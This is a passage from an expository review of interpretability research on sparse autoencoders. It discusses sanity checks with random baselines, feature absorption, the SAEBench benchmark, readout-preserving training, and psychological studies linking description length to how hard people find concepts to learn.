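A measure of how many different words a feature responds to did distinguish the trained network from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over words. A feature that responds only to "papers" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words scores 2 bits. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained network, the entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features responded to a wide range of words that still fitted a single label. The measure is only a rough guide to how abstract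 a feature is, because a feature that responds to unrelated words also scores highly.

Tests with known concepts can also distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a billion-parameter Pythia model before and after its training. The language-model ratings differed only slightly, but the SAEs for the trained network did much better when a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from a few SAE features. Part of that gap isn't due to the SAEs, because classifiers that used the raw activations also did worse on the untrained network, with 84% accuracy compared with 94% on the trained one.

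### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised part of each SAE, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, the features' directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, which largely determined when each feature was active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

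The table gives results for SAEs with about 160 active features per token. The editing test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in, while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
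| Random directions | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as high on language-model ratings, at 0.87 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

That conclusion relies heavily on the soft-frozen version, which could still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The near-tie therefore shows that features can do well on the tests when they are only roughly right, which is less damaging than if random features could do well.

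The fully random directions did clearly worse on error and editing, and a bit count that included the error would reflect the larger error. By the rate-distortion formula, closing the gap in explained variance would take at most ½ log₂(0.42/0.15) ≈ 0.74 bits per number, or about 1,700 bits per token, on top of roughly 3,700 for the active features.

Recognising a concept from a single feature was a weaker test. With 225 active features, the SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With so many features, some will match a concept by chance. The encoder of the SAE with random directions was also trained to learn when each feature should be active, so only half of that SAE was random.

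The team ran a separate experiment on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on 6% of samples and others on three in a million. Four types of SAE, each with the right size and sparsity, all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, which contribute almost nothing to the average error. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others found 3 out of 3,200.

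This experiment assumes that the data have a correct dictionary, which is disputed for real networks. It also leaves out correlations between features. But it shows that even when a correct dictionary exists, an SAE can have a reasonable reconstruction error at the right sparsity and still miss nearly all of that dictionary.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make a feature's label misleading. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". The SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that word. The reconstruction is still exact, but the general feature is now inactive on a word that fits its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*.

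They proved that training rewards it. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs where both concepts occur, and p₁₀ the share where only the general one does. Let δ run from 0, where the specific feature contains none of the general direction, to 1, where it contains all of it. In their simplified model the reconstruction error is zero for every δ, and the average total strength of the two features is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

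Many SAEs penalise this total directly. In a toy experiment, the general concept occurred on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so full absorption lowered the total from 0.30 to 0.25. The SAE trained on this data learned the absorbed version. An SAE trained on data where the two concepts occurred independently learned both correctly.

Description length doesn't automatically prevent this. As with animals and birds, the absorbed version takes fewer bits unless the code uses the hierarchy.

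Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The general feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". The feature for "short" was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature was, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the feature outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect, so the reduction evidently came from losing the absorbed part.

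The same thing happened in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it happened more often in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature has clearly taken over. It covers only first letters, where the right answer is known, and it doesn't work in later layers, because by then the model has moved the information to another position in the text. It is unclear how often absorption affects more important concepts. Someone using a feature to detect deception, for example, would want to know about its exceptions, but neither the error nor the sparsity would reveal them.

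### Better sparsity scores and practical tasks

Most new types of SAE are meant to lower the error at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether lower error leads to better results on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. These include reconstruction, absorption, language-model ratings, editing facts as in the Paris example, and removing dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities.

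The rankings often disagreed. A *Matryoshka* SAE, which learns general and specific features at several levels, had a slightly higher error than the best alternatives at the same L0, but it did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. When dictionary size and L0 are equal, the simple bound assigns every type of SAE the same number of bits, so a researcher who picked the type with the lowest error for those bits would have rejected the Matryoshka SAE.

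Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and language-model ratings, but they worsened absorption for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The best number of active features (L0) also depended on the task. Some tests of whether concepts were separate favoured more than 400, while Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Choosing by bit count at a single error tolerance would give the same SAE for all these purposes.

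The benchmark has weaknesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines how much its scores change with the random seed, whether they agree with known answers on synthetic data, and whether they can distinguish SAEs from different stages of training. It recommends that researchers stop using two of the measures. The Matryoshka SAE had done best on both, so its remaining leads are on absorption, fact editing and recognising concepts from single features. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of the single-feature test, and even that separated variants of one SAE type poorly.

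SAEBench also doesn't settle whether description length predicts practical results better than sparsity does. Ayonrinde and two of the benchmark's other developers explored an MDL evaluation, but it is not among the eight measures.

### How a small average error can lose useful information

Squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones a later task needs. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Dropping the second direction loses about 1% of the total variance. But if only that direction shows whether a sentence is a question, a classifier can no longer identify questions.

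Deshpande measures this loss through *readouts*, simple linear predictors fitted to the activations. In a simplified case where compression either keeps or drops a whole direction, dropping one with variance v costs

(v / (v + λ))²,

where λ controls how strongly the predictor avoids large weights. With λ = 0.1, the two directions cost 0.998 and 0.826. They are nearly equally important to readouts, although their squared errors differ a hundredfold.

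Like squared error, this measure would still drop the smaller direction first. The order can change only if someone specifies which tasks matter. In an experiment on synthetic data, Deshpande named a family of tasks in advance and trained an SAE to protect them. The typical disturbance to those tasks fell by 25%, with no observed increase in reconstruction error.

In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, the new training goal gave all readouts equal weight, but the benefit was uneven. Between 67% and 69% of randomly chosen prediction targets clearly did better with the new SAEs, while about 9% or 10% did better with the ordinary ones. On the test of identifying which of two named people receives something, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower when the network used the new reconstructions. The researcher can refit a readout to a changed activation, but the rest of the network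 keeps its original weights.

The extra training didn't make features correspond to concepts more neatly either. On a small Pythia model, classifiers limited to five features did slightly worse after it across 60 groups of concepts. The experiments used three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and one pair on Pythia. The effect sizes may therefore not carry over to other models, though the argument about squared error doesn't depend on those sizes.

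### Length and difficulty for people

The experiments above relied mostly on language models and automatic classifiers, so they give little evidence about human readers. Psychologists have tested the link between length and difficulty more directly, though not with explanations of networks. In 2000 Jacob Feldman had people learn categories of 41 logically distinct types, made up of simple objects with yes-or-no properties. He measured a category's length by counting the property names in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The difficulty of learning a category was roughly proportional to this length.

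| Category | Shortest formula | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Large and red | large and red | 2 |
| Large or red, but not both | (large and not red) or (red and not large) | 4 |
| An odd number of large, red and round | a nested version of the second formula | 10 |

This is good evidence that people find some compressible rules easier to learn, but the theory's predictions depend on the language used to describe the rules. If the language also had a word for "exactly one of", the second category's description would be as short as the first's, and the theory would no longer predict that the second is harder to learn. Feldman's result therefore supports one particular measure of length as a guide to difficulty. It also concerns learning a rule from examples, whereas someone reading an explanation of a network already has the rule and needs to understand and use it.

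In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues studied how people and language models group everyday items into categories such as birds and furniture. They scored each grouping by adding its information-theoretic complexity to the spread of the items' vectors within each group. Groups formed from the models' own vectors broadly matched human categories, but the models poorly captured which members people consider typical, such as a robin among birds. The models' groups had better compression scores than the human ones. The researchers suggest that people give up some compression to keep distinctions that are useful in context.

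Part of that difference may come from the method, because the clustering procedure directly reduces the spread of the models' vectors, while people formed their categories without seeing those vectors. Even so, the grouping with the best compression score was not the one people use, which is evidence against the idea that compressing a network will automatically produce human concepts.

*Concept-based explanations* explain a network's decision by listing named concepts. In 2023 Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues reported from studies with people that such explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands. For comparison, the GPT-2 SAE has 65 active features on an average token, and the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues needs 205 pieces. This limit, found for concepts in pictures, may not apply to these methods, but it suggests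 that a list can be short by the standards of compression and still too long for a reader to use.

Some methods look directly for the shortest useful list. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts that preserve an image classifier's decision when all other concepts are erased, and from which no concept can be dropped. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A few short sets covered most of the images in a group. However, a set of five concepts can meet this definition even if a different concept would be enough by itself. The definition also refers only to the classifier's decision, so it doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the set helpful.

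The number of concepts also differs from description length. Naming ten concepts takes more bits when the dictionary is larger, but a reader still sees ten labels. None of these studies tested whether the number of bits in an explanation of a network predicts how well people understand it.
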